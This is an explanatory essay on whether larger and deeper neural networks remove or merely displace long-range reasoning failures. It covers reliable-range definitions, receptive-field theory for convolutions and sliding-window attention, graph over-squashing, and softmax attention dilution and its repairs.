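# Whether more depth and scale remove long-range reasoning failures or only move them

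## What counts as long range, and what it means to remove a failure or move it

A long-range reasoning failure is an error that a neural network makes because the answer depends on pieces of information that are far apart in its input, or on a long chain of dependent steps. A language model may apply a contract's definition correctly when it appears just above the clause that uses it, but wrongly when the two are two hundred pages apart. A board-game program may judge a small group of pieces well but a sprawling one badly. Developers have mostly responded by building networks with more layers and parameters and training them on more data, and these networks do better. Researchers disagree about whether the improvement removes these failures or only moves them to greater distances and other kinds of input. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they use "far", "reliable"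 and "solved" loosely.

### Networks, tokens and context windows

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a text or a board position, into an output through many simple arithmetic operations. The operations are arranged in layers, each of which computes new numbers from those the previous layer produced. Depth is the number of layers an input passes through in one pass of the network, and width is how many numbers a layer computes for each position in the input. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the layers, which training sets by small corrections over many examples. Scale is the combined size of a model and its training, measured by parameters, data and computation.

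Layers differ in how far they carry information. A convolution computes each new value from a small neighbourhood in the layer below, such as a three-by-three patch of a board, and applies the same parameters everywhere. Attention computes each new value as a weighted mix of values from across the input, with weights that depend on the content. Two distant points therefore need many convolutional layers to affect each other but only one layer of attention, although a connection that the architecture allows may carry very little influence in practice.

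Language models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts it at about 2,048 tokens for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) notes that current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, accept up to a million. Many models also write out intermediate steps, called written reasoning or chain of thought, before they answer. Each written token takes another pass through all the layers, so writing lets a network of fixed depth carry out a longer computation than it could in a single pass.

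### Two kinds of distance

Span is how far apart the needed pieces of information are in the input. Dependent steps are operations that must happen in order because each uses the result of the one before.

Suppose a model receives a 500,000-token archive that opens with the code to a safe, and a question at the end asks for the code. Counting the question as one of the pieces, the span is about 500,000 tokens, but finding the code takes only one step. Now suppose the model receives a single page with ten statements in jumbled order. Anna's parcel is wherever Ben's is, Ben's is wherever Carla's is, and so on down to the tenth statement, which puts Jan's parcel in Lisbon. Finding Anna's parcel takes ten steps in a fixed order, but the whole puzzle fits within a few hundred tokens.

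Counting steps takes some care when a problem branches. Qin and colleagues draw the derivation of an answer as a graph, with a node for each lookup or inference and an arrow wherever one operation uses another's result. They then count the nodes on the longest path. One of their examples asks which of two films came out first. The two release years are separate lookups that can happen side by side, and the comparison comes after both, so the count is two. Asking for the earliest of ten films would add eight lookups and, if a single comparison can take in all ten years, no further step. (Their measure of span runs from the first piece of evidence to the last and leaves the question out. By that measure the safe code has almost no span, which is why the question counts here.)

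METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running set of measurements by an independent evaluator, similarly rates tasks by how long a skilled person needs to complete them. Debugging a system in which every fix exposes the next problem counts as a long task, but searching a ten-million-word text does not, because many workers could split up the search.

Tests on real models have also varied the two distances, text length and number of reasoning steps, separately. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on texts of roughly 2,000, 16,000 and 28,000 tokens. The model retrieved four planted facts in 30 of 30 trials at every length. When it had to follow a value through six assignments, of the form "X2 = X1, X3 = X2", it succeeded in 30 of 30 trials at 2,000 tokens, 9 at 16,000 and 10 at 28,000. The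 model could therefore retrieve facts from a long text and follow six steps in a short one, but it could not reliably follow six steps through a long text. The retrieval and tracking tasks had different generators and scoring rules, so the exact gap between them means little, but it is hard to attribute a drop from 30 to 9 on tracking, with no drop on retrieval, to scoring. *LooGLE v2* (2025) varied the number of steps instead, and reports that accuracy fell as chains of function calls grew from two to four while input length stayed fixed.

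### The reliable range

For a given model, family of tasks, measure of distance and required accuracy *q*, the reliable range is the largest distance *d* such that the model's accuracy is at least *q* at every distance up to *d*.

Several authors use similar quantities. In *RULER*, a set of synthetic long-text tests, Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) defined a model's "effective length" as the longest tested length at which it scored above 85.6%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) ties the term to a defined workload, on the grounds that a model may retrieve one fact from 128,000 tokens but have a much shorter useful length for a code change that involves several files.

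The reliable range is defined using "at every distance up to *d*" because accuracy does not always fall steadily as distance grows. In the fact-checking tests of *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026), two Qwen3 models did worse at 4,000 tokens than at 2,000, then partly recovered at 8,000. If the threshold were between a model's accuracy at 4,000 tokens and its accuracy at 8,000, the longest length that passes would be at least 8,000 tokens, even though the model fails at 4,000. Its reliable range would be less than 4,000 tokens.

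An invented curve shows how much hangs on *q*. Let accuracy at distance *d* be

accuracy(*d*) = 1 / (1 + (*d*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the distance at which the model succeeds half the time and β sets how steeply accuracy falls. Solving for the distance at which accuracy equals *q* gives *d* = *h*(1/*q* − 1)^(1/β), the same formula that METR (2026) uses to convert a fitted curve into a time horizon at any success rate. With *h* = 100,000 tokens and β = 1, the ranges are:

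| Required accuracy | Reliable range (tokens) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100,000 |
| 80% | 25,000 |
| 90% | about 11,100 |
| 99% | about 1,010 |
| 99.9% | about 100 |

The same hypothetical model can handle a short novel or only a page and a half, depending on how often its user can tolerate an error. A steeper curve narrows this gap. With β = 2, the range at 99% is about 10,000 tokens. If scaling multiplies *h* by ten but keeps the table's value of β, every row of the table grows tenfold, and the range at 99% is still 99 times shorter than the range at 50%.

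*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) provides a real curve, based on logic puzzles. Each puzzle consists of facts, rules and a statement, and the model must decide whether the statement follows. Distance is the number of rules on the longest chain, so a statement that is itself a listed fact has distance zero (Qin and colleagues would count it as one). In the original puzzles, longer chains come with longer texts (correlation 0.97), so the researchers built a second set in which questions of every chain length refer to the same texts. The accuracies below are averages over four open models.

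| Rules in longest chain | Median tokens, original puzzles | Accuracy, original puzzles | Accuracy, text held at about 2,600 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 133 | 99.1% | 85.5% |
| 2 | 197 | 99.1% | 83.3% |
| 4 | 351 | 97.8% | 77.3% |
| 6 | 690 | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| 8 | 1,329 | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| 10 | 2,543 | 69.8% | 68.3% |

At a required accuracy of 80%, the range is eight rules in the original puzzles but two in the longer shared texts. A range therefore means little unless it is given in both dependent steps and span of text. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on these yes-or-no questions, so the required accuracy must be well above that to be meaningful. All of the texts are much shorter than the models' context windows, the smallest of which is 262,000 tokens.

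A small change in the threshold can greatly change a model's effective length. Hsieh and colleagues used a cut-off of 85.6%, which was just the score of an older model, Llama2-7B, at 4,000 tokens. One long-context version of Llama 3 scored 85.4% at 32,000 tokens, so it received an effective length of 16,000. A cut-off of 85% would have doubled that to 32,000.

The tests limit how precisely the range can be measured. Verma recommends reporting a bracket ("between 2,000 and 16,000 tokens") when the tests skip the lengths in between, and "at least" when the model never fell below the threshold. The number of trials also limits what accuracy can be claimed. Thirty successes in thirty trials are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true accuracy of only about 90%. Showing 99% takes roughly 300 trials without an error at each distance. METR gives a similar reason for publishing horizons at 50%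 and 80% but not at 99%. It says the higher level would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. METR expects the trend at higher levels to resemble the trends it has measured, which seems reasonable but is an extrapolation.

One objection is that any fixed *q* is arbitrary, since people also fail more often on longer tasks. The essay *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead proposes using the longest horizon over which a model is more reliable than the human baseline. By that measure, the horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. This is useful for deciding whether to give a job to a model, but less useful for deciding whether a failure has gone away, because a model can match people and still fail.

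Whatever the threshold, a range applies only to the family of tasks on which it was measured. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) put them 40 to 100 times lower for visual computer use than for software and research tasks.

### Removed, moved outward, or moved to another measure

A domain is a stated set of inputs. Scaling has removed a failure on a domain, at accuracy *q*, if the larger model's reliable range covers every input in the domain. It has moved the failure outward if the range has grown on the same measure but still ends inside the domain. It has moved the failure to another measure if the original kind of distance no longer predicts the errors but something else does, such as how scattered the evidence is or the shape of the problem.

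Whether a failure counts as removed or only moved can depend on the domain, even when the data are the same. Verma gave the six-step tracking test to two larger models of the same family, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, and both scored 30 out of 30 at every tested length. At a required accuracy of 85%, the larger models no longer show the failure on such problems up to 28,000 tokens. But if the domain includes such problems at any length, the result shows only that the failure moved to longer ones, by an unknown amount. Verma also cautions that the comparison does not isolate parameter count as the cause. Hsieh and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing three sizes of the Yi model with the same training data and the same training length. The 34-billion-parameter version beat the 6-billion one at 4,000 tokens and lost less accuracy as the text grew.

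It is harder to establish that a failure has moved to another measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated the input length at which models still score 80% on two long-text tests. For the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the estimate was about 877,000 tokens, partly extrapolated because one of the tests stops at 192,000. The other test asks for a particular passage from a long conversation, and the estimate used its easiest setting, with one similar passage as a distractor. With seven distractors, the same model scored above 80% only at 8,000 tokens. Span was nearly no longer the obstacle in the easy setting, but the number of distractors had become one.

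There is too little evidence to conclude that scaling *caused* the second failure. Earlier models would presumably have done no better with seven distractors, but nobody had reason to test them because they already failed the easy version. Showing that a failure moved, in the strict sense, requires measurements on both scales before and after the change. A new model's failure on a new, harder test shows only that some failure remains. The distinction matters for prediction because the next round of scaling may fix a failure that was there all along, but may not fix one that each repair creates afresh.

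### Three cases that strain the definitions

Text can always get longer, but distance on a Go board has a maximum. The board has 19 lines in each direction, so no two points are more than 36 steps apart along the lines. If a program is reliable at every distance up to 36, there is no longer distance at which it could fail, and someone could in principle establish that the long-range failure has been removed. However, a chain of connected stones can wind across the board for well over a hundred points, so its path length is a different measure with a much higher maximum. Accuracy at a given distance is also an average over many positions, so a program that is reliable at every distance may still fail in particular positions. Strong Go programs have misjudged encircling groups, which suggests that errors may depend more on a group's shape than on its length.

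A claim that a failure has been "removed within the context window" can become false when someone enlarges the window. In 2025 Anthropic raised the window of Claude Sonnet 4 from 200,000 tokens to a million, as Simon Willison noted. Qwen3-8B has a native window of 32,768 tokens, which can be extended to 131,072 with YaRN, a method that rescales how the model represents positions, according to *Davinci-Tool* (2026). Suppose tests had shown 99% accuracy for that model at every span up to 32,768 tokens. The claim could then be true until a user switched on YaRN and false afterward, even though no parameter had changed. Stating the domain as a number of tokens avoids this problem. The original claim still needs a fresh test after the change, because a longer window can reduce accuracy at lengths the shorter one already covered. Hsieh and colleagues compared models of equal size and found that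 one trained for a million tokens did worse at 256,000 than one trained for 512,000.

Inputs too long for a model's context window can be counted in two ways. In the evaluation that *Davinci-Tool* describes, the accumulated record of multi-step tool use exceeded a limit of 40,960 tokens, and Qwen3-8B received no valid score. If the domain is "tool-use tasks of this kind", those runs are failures, and a larger window would move the failures to longer inputs. If the domain is "inputs the model accepts", the runs fall outside it. The first definition is probably more useful to someone who wants the work done. Under either definition, the size of the window does not show the range over which the model is reliable. Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025, has a window of ten million tokens, but Epoch AI put the input length at which it scores 80% at 464 tokens.

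A failure can be so rare that only a deliberate search finds it. A model might err on one input in a million, always of the same type. A test of ten thousand random inputs would miss that type about 99 times out of 100. The reliable range would cover the domain at any accuracy that a realistic test could check, so the failure would count as removed by the definition above. Yet an adversary who discovered the type could produce such inputs at will, and the model would get nearly all of them wrong.

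Errors do tend to concentrate in this way, even when they are common. According to METR, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and varied on the rest, so few individual tasks had a success rate near the average of about 50%. The split was starker on the logic puzzles of Al-Negheimish and colleagues. With chains of 22 rules, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of 100 statements that did follow, and correctly rejected 91 of 100 that did not. Its overall accuracy was close to chance, but someone who posed only provable statements would have received a wrong answer almost every time.

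The definition still works if the description of the domain includes who picks the inputs. The same model can have a long reliable range on inputs drawn at random and almost none on inputs chosen by an adversary. A claim that a failure has been removed against an adversary also depends on how much effort went into the search, since a search that finds no failures may have been too short or covered the wrong inputs.

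## How far influence travels in networks with local connections

When each layer of a network connects only neighbouring positions, the number of layers sets a hard limit on how far information can travel. A convolution three positions wide carries information one position to each side, so after 40 such layers an output can depend only on inputs up to 40 positions away. If the correct answer depends on an input 41 positions away, the network cannot determine it reliably. The inputs within the limit make up the output's theoretical receptive field. For *n* stacked layers of width *k*, this field is *n*(*k* − 1) + 1 positions wide, or 81 for 40 layers of width three.

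Each added layer moves this limit outward by the same amount, but influence inside the limit spreads much more slowly. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2016) showed this by counting the paths along which influence can travel.

### Counting the paths

Luo and colleagues measured an input's influence by a partial derivative, which is how much the output changes when that input changes slightly. For a single row of pixels and layers that only add up three neighbouring values, this derivative equals the number of paths from the input to the output. A path moves left, stays put or moves right at each layer. After two layers, the path counts for the inputs that can reach the output are 1, 2, 3, 2, 1. After three, they are 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1. After 40, each outermost input still has one path and the central input has nearly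 10^18.

Dividing each count by the total gives the probabilities of a random walk. Each layer adds an independent step, spread evenly over *k* positions, with variance (*k*² − 1)/12. Variances of independent steps add, so after *n* layers influence roughly follows a bell curve with standard deviation

σ = √(*n*(*k*² − 1)/12)

The effective receptive field is the part of the input with a non-negligible influence, which Luo and colleagues took in their experiments to be everything within two standard deviations of the centre. For *k* = 3:

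| Layers | Theoretical field | Standard deviation | Effective field | Share of theoretical field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 2.6 | about 10 | 49% |
| 40 | 81 | 5.2 | about 21 | 26% |
| 160 | 321 | 10.3 | about 41 | 13% |

Quadrupling a network's depth doubles its effective receptive field but halves the share of the theoretical receptive field that the effective field fills. A hundred layers are enough to connect points 100 positions apart, but it would take 15,000 layers for the standard deviation of the influence to reach 100 positions.

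Real networks have unequal weights, many of them negative, and non-linear operations between layers. Luo and colleagues partly extended the result to such networks. With random weights that average zero, the expected derivative is zero everywhere, but its variance follows the same bell curve. This also holds for ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, if one assumes that its on-off pattern is independent of the weights. In simulations, the effective field grew as depth to the power 0.56, and its share of the theoretical field shrank as depth to the power −0.43. The theory predicts exponents of 0.5 and −0.5.

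The bell curve describes untrained networks and does not limit what a trained one could do. If every layer puts all its weight on the left-hand neighbour, each layer copies the whole row one position to the right, so 40 layers carry a value 40 positions without weakening it. The practical question is how far training moves the weights toward this pattern.

### What training and architecture change

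Training widened the effective field in the two image networks that Luo and colleagues examined. Both were ResNets, whose residual (or skip) connections add a layer's input directly to its output. The first classified photographs 32 pixels across and had a theoretical field 74 pixels wide. Its effective field grew markedly during training but did not fill the picture when the network reached 89% accuracy. The second labelled every part of a street scene. Its effective field grew with training from about 100 pixels to about 150, which was less than a third of the 505-pixel theoretical field.

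Residual connections shrink the effective field because a path that goes through one takes no step. If half the influence at each layer bypasses the convolution, the variance halves and the bell curve is about 30% narrower. Subsampling enlarges the field because a layer that keeps every second value doubles the number of pixels each later step covers. The street-scene network did this four times, so a step in its last layers covered 16 pixels. Dilated convolutions, which leave gaps between the positions they combine, also lengthen the steps. In a 15-layer network, replacing three ordinary layers with subsampling or dilated ones enlarged the effective field considerably. Luo and colleagues also tried starting training with larger weights at the edges of each kernel (the grid of weights that a convolution applies). Training sped up by 30% in a few cases, but the benefit was inconsistent.

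The formula suggests that wide kernels should extend influence further than extra layers, since σ grows in proportion to *k* but only as the square root of *n*. A single kernel 31 positions wide has a standard deviation of 8.9. Fifteen layers of width three have the same theoretical field, but it takes 120 such layers to match the standard deviation. Ding, Zhang and colleagues, in *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022), tested the idea with RepLKNet, a convolutional network with very large kernels. They mapped how much each pixel of 50 photographs contributed to the centre of a network's final layer. The region of contributing pixels was barely wider in a ResNet of 152 layers than in one of 101. It was much wider in RepLKNet, and wider with kernels of up to 31 than with kernels of up to 13. RepLKNet differs from ResNet in more than kernel size, but its two versions have the same number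 of layers, so the difference between them is good evidence that larger kernels widen the region.

How much the wider field helped depended on the task. Enlarging RepLKNet's kernels from 3 to 13 raised accuracy at classifying whole photographs from 82.1% to 83.0%, and enlarging them further, to as much as 31, added almost nothing. On a task that requires a label for every pixel, the first enlargement added 2.3 points to the score and the second added another 0.8. Classifying a photograph may not require much long-range information. Ding and colleagues also found that large kernels make a network rely more on shape and less on texture, which could account for some of the gain.

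Residual connections narrow the receptive field, but removing them to widen it would sacrifice too much accuracy. When MobileNet V2, a small image network, was given 13-wide kernels, it reached 72.5% accuracy with residual connections and 54.0% without them.

### Sliding windows in language models

Full attention, which covers the whole text, requires computation that grows with the square of the text's length. Sliding-window attention requires less because each token draws only on the *W* most recent tokens, including itself. Mistral 7B uses it in every layer, and Meta's Muse Glimmer, released in 2026, follows every three such layers with one of full attention. A windowed layer reaches back *W* − 1 tokens, so *L* stacked layers reach back *L*(*W* − 1). *LT2* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that running one windowed block *T* times extends the theoretical reach as far as stacking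 *T* separate blocks, with a fraction of the parameters.

Papers use the term "effective receptive field" inconsistently. Deng and colleagues use it for the product of passes and window size, and *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) uses it the same way for stacked layers. Luo and colleagues call that product the theoretical field. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) distinguishes the two fields and describes the effective field as growing much more slowly than in proportion to depth.

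Guangxuan Xiao's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* (MIT HAN Lab, 2025) argues that effective range grows slowly with depth. The blog post *what i've been reading* (2025) works through the algebra, assuming that each layer replaces a token's state with the plain average of the states in its window of *W* tokens. Influence then moves a random distance of 0 to *W* − 1 tokens per layer. After *L* layers, the total distance follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.29*W*√*L*. The post takes two standard deviations, about 0.58*W*√*L*, as the effective range.

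However, that figure is the width of the curve, not its distance from the current token. In an image, steps to the left and right cancel out, so the curve stays centred on the output. *SoLA-Vision* (2026) makes the same square-root argument for stacked attention layers in image models and explicitly assumes that the steps average zero. A language model's windows extend only backward, so the centre of the curve moves back by the average hop, (*W* − 1)/2, at every layer. With *W* = 1,000 and 100 layers, the centre is about 50,000 tokens back and the standard deviation is about 2,900. Nearly all the influence would come from the middle of the theoretical field and almost none from the latest sentence, which shows that averaging without residual connections is unrealistic.

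Xiao's main result adds the residual connections. Each layer keeps a fraction *a* of a token's state and takes the remaining 1 − *a* from the window's average. Crossing a distance *d* takes at least *d*/*W* hops, and each hop multiplies the influence by 1 − *a*. Influence at distance *d* should then be at most about (1 − *a*)^(*d*/*W*), whatever the depth. With *a* = 0.9, the limit is about 10% at distance *W* and 1% at 2*W*, so a 1% cutoff puts the range at about 2*W*. With *a* = 0.95, the range is about 1.5*W*.

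This bound leaves out the number of routes. The factor (1 − *a*)^(*d*/*W*) measures how much influence weakens when the hops occur at one particular set of layers, but there are about 17 trillion ways to pick ten layers out of 100. When all the routes in the same model are added up, influence moves back by an average of (1 − *a*)(*W* − 1)/2 per layer, or about 5% of a window when *a* = 0.9. After 100 layers, the average distance is about five windows, and about 97% of the influence comes from more than two windows back. Under Xiao's assumptions, then, depth extends reach in proportion to the number of layers, although the average distance is only a twentieth of the theoretical maximum.

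The result depends heavily on the assumption that *a* is fixed. If every layer instead adds an update of equal size to a running total, each later update is a smaller fraction of that total. The average distance then grows only with the logarithm of depth, to about 2.1 windows after 100 layers and 3.2 after 1,000. This is close to Xiao's conclusion but rests on a different premise.

### Attention that copies

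The assumption of averaging is harder to defend, because trained attention can put nearly all its weight on a single token and copy information from it into the current state, where later tokens can copy it again. A chain of exact copies loses no information and could in principle span the whole theoretical receptive field, like the convolution that shifts its row by one position.

Trained models fall between the two extremes. In *PowerAttention*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) limited the 28-layer model Qwen2-7B to windows of roughly 2,000 tokens and trained it to find a passkey hidden in filler text. It did well on texts of up to 12,000 tokens but degraded badly at 16,000. In texts of 32,000 tokens, it could not recover passkeys from the first half. Its reach was about six windows, which is three times what Xiao's formula gives for *a* = 0.9 but far short of the theoretical field of more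 than 50,000 tokens. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to read the passkey from the model's internal states, and found that the information advanced by a roughly constant distance per layer.

The same study shows how much the pattern of connections matters. PowerAttention links each block of text to a few recent blocks and to others at distances of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, using as many connections as the sliding window. Influence can then cross 32,000 tokens within six layers. After the same passkey training, the model retrieved passkeys across that whole length. This advantage did not appear in ordinary language modelling, where the sliding window predicted text at 32,000 tokens slightly better than any of the four other sparse patterns tested. On the RULER tests at that length, where all five sparse versions of the model kept some full-attention layers, the sliding window scored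 lowest, at 34.9% against 50.7% for PowerAttention. A model with full attention in every layer scored 79.2%.

DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, tested whether models relay information through intermediate tokens without being trained to do so. They let five models keep the stored states of only the latest 512 tokens, so older tokens could affect the answer only through information carried by later ones. The models had to identify a secret code from four options. When the code had just left the stored window, Muse Glimmer was right 100% of the time, Mistral 7B 97% and Llama 3.1 8B 82%, while two small Qwen2.5 models managed 47% and 32%. In a harder version, the instruction specifying which code mattered came at least 512 tokens before the code, and the code was 32 to 256 tokens outside the window. Muse Glimmer's accuracy fell to 62.9% and Mistral's to 39.9%, and the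 other three were close to the 25% expected from guessing.

All five models did well when they could use the whole text, so the relay failed. Even the longest relay in these tests covered fewer than four windows. The two best models are the only two designed with sliding windows, which suggests that training with windows teaches a model to pass information along. But they also differ from the others in size and training, and DeLise and Cromelin propose matched models as the proper test.

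### Bottlenecks in graph networks

In a graph neural network, each node repeatedly updates its state from the states of its neighbours. A distant node can fail to influence another because there are too few layers to carry its information or because the state vectors are too small to hold it. Alon and Yahav (2021), in *On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications*, called the second problem over-squashing. In a binary tree, the root depends on 2 leaves at distance one, 1,024 at distance ten and about a million at distance twenty. All of that information has to pass through state vectors of fixed size. Adding layers increases the number of leaves that can in principle influence the root, but it doesn't enlarge the vectors.

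Di Giovanni and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Over-Squashing in Message Passing Neural Networks* that greater width can reduce over-squashing, though it also makes the whole network more sensitive to its inputs. Greater depth cannot reduce it, because vanishing derivatives become the main problem once there are many more layers than the distance requires. The shape of the graph matters most. Influence is weakest between nodes with a long commute time, which is the average number of steps a random walk takes to go from one to the other and back. Adding edges that shorten the commute time is therefore the most direct remedy, and the wide kernels of RepLKNet and the long links of PowerAttention both resemble this approach.

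Images and text are less prone to this bottleneck than trees. The number of points within *n* steps grows in proportion to *n* in text and *n*² in an image grid, but exponentially in a tree. Widening the network is therefore more likely to be enough for text and images, although a task that needs every distant detail would still eventually exceed the network's capacity.

### Influence is not the same as correct use

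Most of the theory above concerns how strongly an output responds to an input, but a strong response can be useless. For example, a network that mixed a little noise from every distant pixel into its output would have a wide effective receptive field but no skill. Wider connections can also make a model worse at long range. *Short Window Attention Enables Long-Term Memorization* studied a model that combines sliding-window attention with recurrent layers, which carry a running memory through the text. Larger windows hurt its performance on long texts, apparently because a model that can rely on its window learns to use its memory less well.

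The measure can also miss inputs that matter, because a derivative describes the effect of a tiny change. If a unit outputs 1 when a distant pixel is brighter than some threshold and 0 otherwise, its derivative is zero almost everywhere, even though that pixel decides the output. Swapping one word for another is also a large change, so a derivative can miss its effect. Luo and colleagues also averaged over inputs, which would hide the influence of a distant region that the network uses only in rare positions. A weak signal is not necessarily lost, since later layers can amplify anything that stands out from the noise around it, so the 1% cutoff in Xiao's calculation is arbitrary. Behavioural tests have a related weakness, as DeLise and Cromelin point out, because a model that fails to name the code may still hold information about it in a form it cannot use.

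Only the theoretical receptive field supports a firm conclusion, which is that a network must fail when the deciding information lies outside it. More layers of the same kind move that failure farther out but don't remove it for inputs of unlimited length. Inside the field, the reliable range has to be determined by tests on actual tasks, such as the 12,000-token range for passkeys. On inputs of fixed size, enough depth does remove the hard limit. For example, eighteen layers of three-by-three convolutions connect every point of a Go board to every other. Any long-range failures that remain in a deeper network must come from what it learned to do with those connections.

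## How far influence travels when every token can attend to every other

In a network with full attention, a single layer connects every pair of tokens, so the theoretical receptive field covers the whole input at any depth. Most language models let a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, but the last token, from which the model predicts the next one, can still use the entire text. Unlike a stack of convolutions, such a network has no distance beyond which it must fail, so any limit on its reach must come from how it divides its attention and what happens to information as it passes through the network.

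### Measuring reach without a hard limit

Each attention layer runs several heads side by side, and each head weights the tokens in its own way. A head's mean attention distance is the average distance to the tokens it attends to, weighted by attention. If the token at position *i* gives weight *A*(*i*, *j*) to the token at position *j*, then

mean attention distance = Σ *A*(*i*, *j*) × (*i* − *j*), summed over all *j* up to *i*

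*DeciMamba* (Ben-Kish, Zimerman et al., 2024) adapted this measure to Mamba, which uses recurrent layers instead of attention. In models with 80 million parameters, the mean distance grew with the length of the text but fell sharply as a share of that length. A long mean distance is therefore informative only relative to the length of the text.

The mean attention distance can also fall where the head puts no weight. If a head puts half its weight on the previous token and half on a token 10,000 positions back, the mean is about 5,000. A large attention weight also doesn't guarantee a large influence, because the head multiplies each weight by the token's value vector, which is the content the token passes on. If that vector is tiny, the token passes on almost nothing. The measure covers only one layer at a time, so it misses information that travels through intermediate tokens.

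Gradients, the derivatives that Luo and colleagues measured in image networks, reflect the value vectors and every layer. In *Dissecting Transformer Length Extrapolation via The Lens of Receptive Field Analysis*, Chi, Rudnicky and colleagues (2022) computed the size of the gradient for each input token of a language model, divided it by the total, and summed the shares backward from the latest token. Their version of the effective receptive field is the number of recent tokens needed to reach 99%.

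This cumulative gradient also has limitations. The shares always add up to one, so the curve can look the same whether the output responds strongly to the text or hardly at all. The last 1% can also matter a great deal, because in a text of 100,000 tokens it is a thousand times the average token's share, which is enough to include the influence of one decisive fact.

### How attention dilutes

A head gives every available token a score, raises *e* to that score, and divides the result by the sum over all tokens. This operation is called softmax. Suppose the relevant token's score leads all the others by *D*, and the others are tied. Its weight among *n* tokens is then

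weight = *e*^*D* / (*e*^*D* + *n* − 1)

If the relevant token's attention score is 10 higher than the scores of the other tokens, which are all equal, it gets as much weight as about 22,000 of them combined, since *e*^10 is about 22,000. That gives it about 96% of the total weight in a text of 1,000 tokens but only about 2% in a text of a million. To get a weight *w* in a text of *n* tokens, it needs a lead of *D* = ln(*n* − 1) + ln(*w*/(1 − *w*)), so every tenfold increase in length adds about 2.3 to the required lead.

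| Tokens | Weight with a lead of 10 | Lead needed for a weight of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96% | 9.1 |
| 10,000 | 69% | 11.4 |
| 100,000 | 18% | 13.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 2% | 16.0 |

Distance does not appear in the formula. A fact three tokens back is diluted as much as one at the start of the text, because the dilution depends on how many tokens compete for attention.

A weight of 2% can still be enough for the relevant token to dominate the attention output. If the competitors' value vectors point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel, and their sum grows only with the square root of their number. Among a million tokens, the relevant token's contribution would then be about 22 times as large as the combined contribution of the rest. Dilution does the most damage when the competitors are similar and their value vectors point in the same direction.

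*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that dilution is unavoidable as the number of items, *n*, grows. If scores have fixed upper and lower limits, as they do in transformers with a finite vocabulary, every weight must shrink in proportion to 1/*n*. Veličković and colleagues also trained a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It focused sharply on the right item at those sizes, but its attention spread toward an even average as the sets grew.

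How soon this matters depends on the spread between a head's highest and lowest scores. On a file of about 4,000 tokens of code, the average spread was 5.7 in Google's Gemma 2B and 5.8 in Gemma 7B. Even if one token had the top score and all the rest had the bottom one, a spread of 5.8 would give the top token only about 8% of the weight. An average head therefore cannot single out one token even at that length. But the largest spread in Gemma 7B was 32.7, which could in principle pick out one token among a trillion. The theorem guarantees dilution at some length, and for the sharpest heads that length may be far beyond any context window. (The spread is a generous estimate, since a token's lead over its closest competitors is smaller than its lead over the lowest-scoring token.)

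### Repairing dilution

Because the required lead grows with the logarithm of *n*, one fix is to multiply all scores by a factor that grows at the same rate. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) showed in a simplified model that log *n* is the critical rate. Weaker scaling makes the states of all tokens collapse toward one direction, and stronger scaling makes each token attend only to itself. But the right rate depends on how many competitors score close to the top, according to *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026), and existing proposals range from the square root of log *n* to the square of log *n*.

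Another fix replaces softmax with entmax, a function that can set low weights to exactly zero. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derives how far the scores of relevant tokens must exceed the rest for all other tokens to get zero weight. With one relevant token and a common setting of entmax (α = 1.5), the required gap is 2, regardless of text length.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, tested logarithmic scaling on a full-attention model with 345 million parameters, trained on texts of 8,000 tokens. Without scaling, the model spread its attention over the equivalent of about 85 equally weighted tokens in texts of 8,000 tokens, and nearly 1,200 in texts of 64,000. They then scaled the attention scores without retraining the model, using a modest factor of about 1.28 at 128,000 tokens.

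| Text length | One planted fact, unscaled | One planted fact, scaled | Tracking a variable, unscaled | Tracking a variable, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 99% | 100% | 17% | 19% |
| 32,000 | 75% | 100% | 5% | 18% |
| 64,000 | 1% | 100% | 0% | 21% |
| 128,000 | 0% | 98% | 0% | 6% |

Sharper attention alone restored the model's ability to retrieve a single fact, which is strong evidence that dilution caused that failure. Its ability to track a variable through several assignments barely recovered, although it had scored 54% on that task at 8,000 tokens. The repair therefore moved the retrieval failure to much longer contexts but left the tracking failure at nearly the same length.

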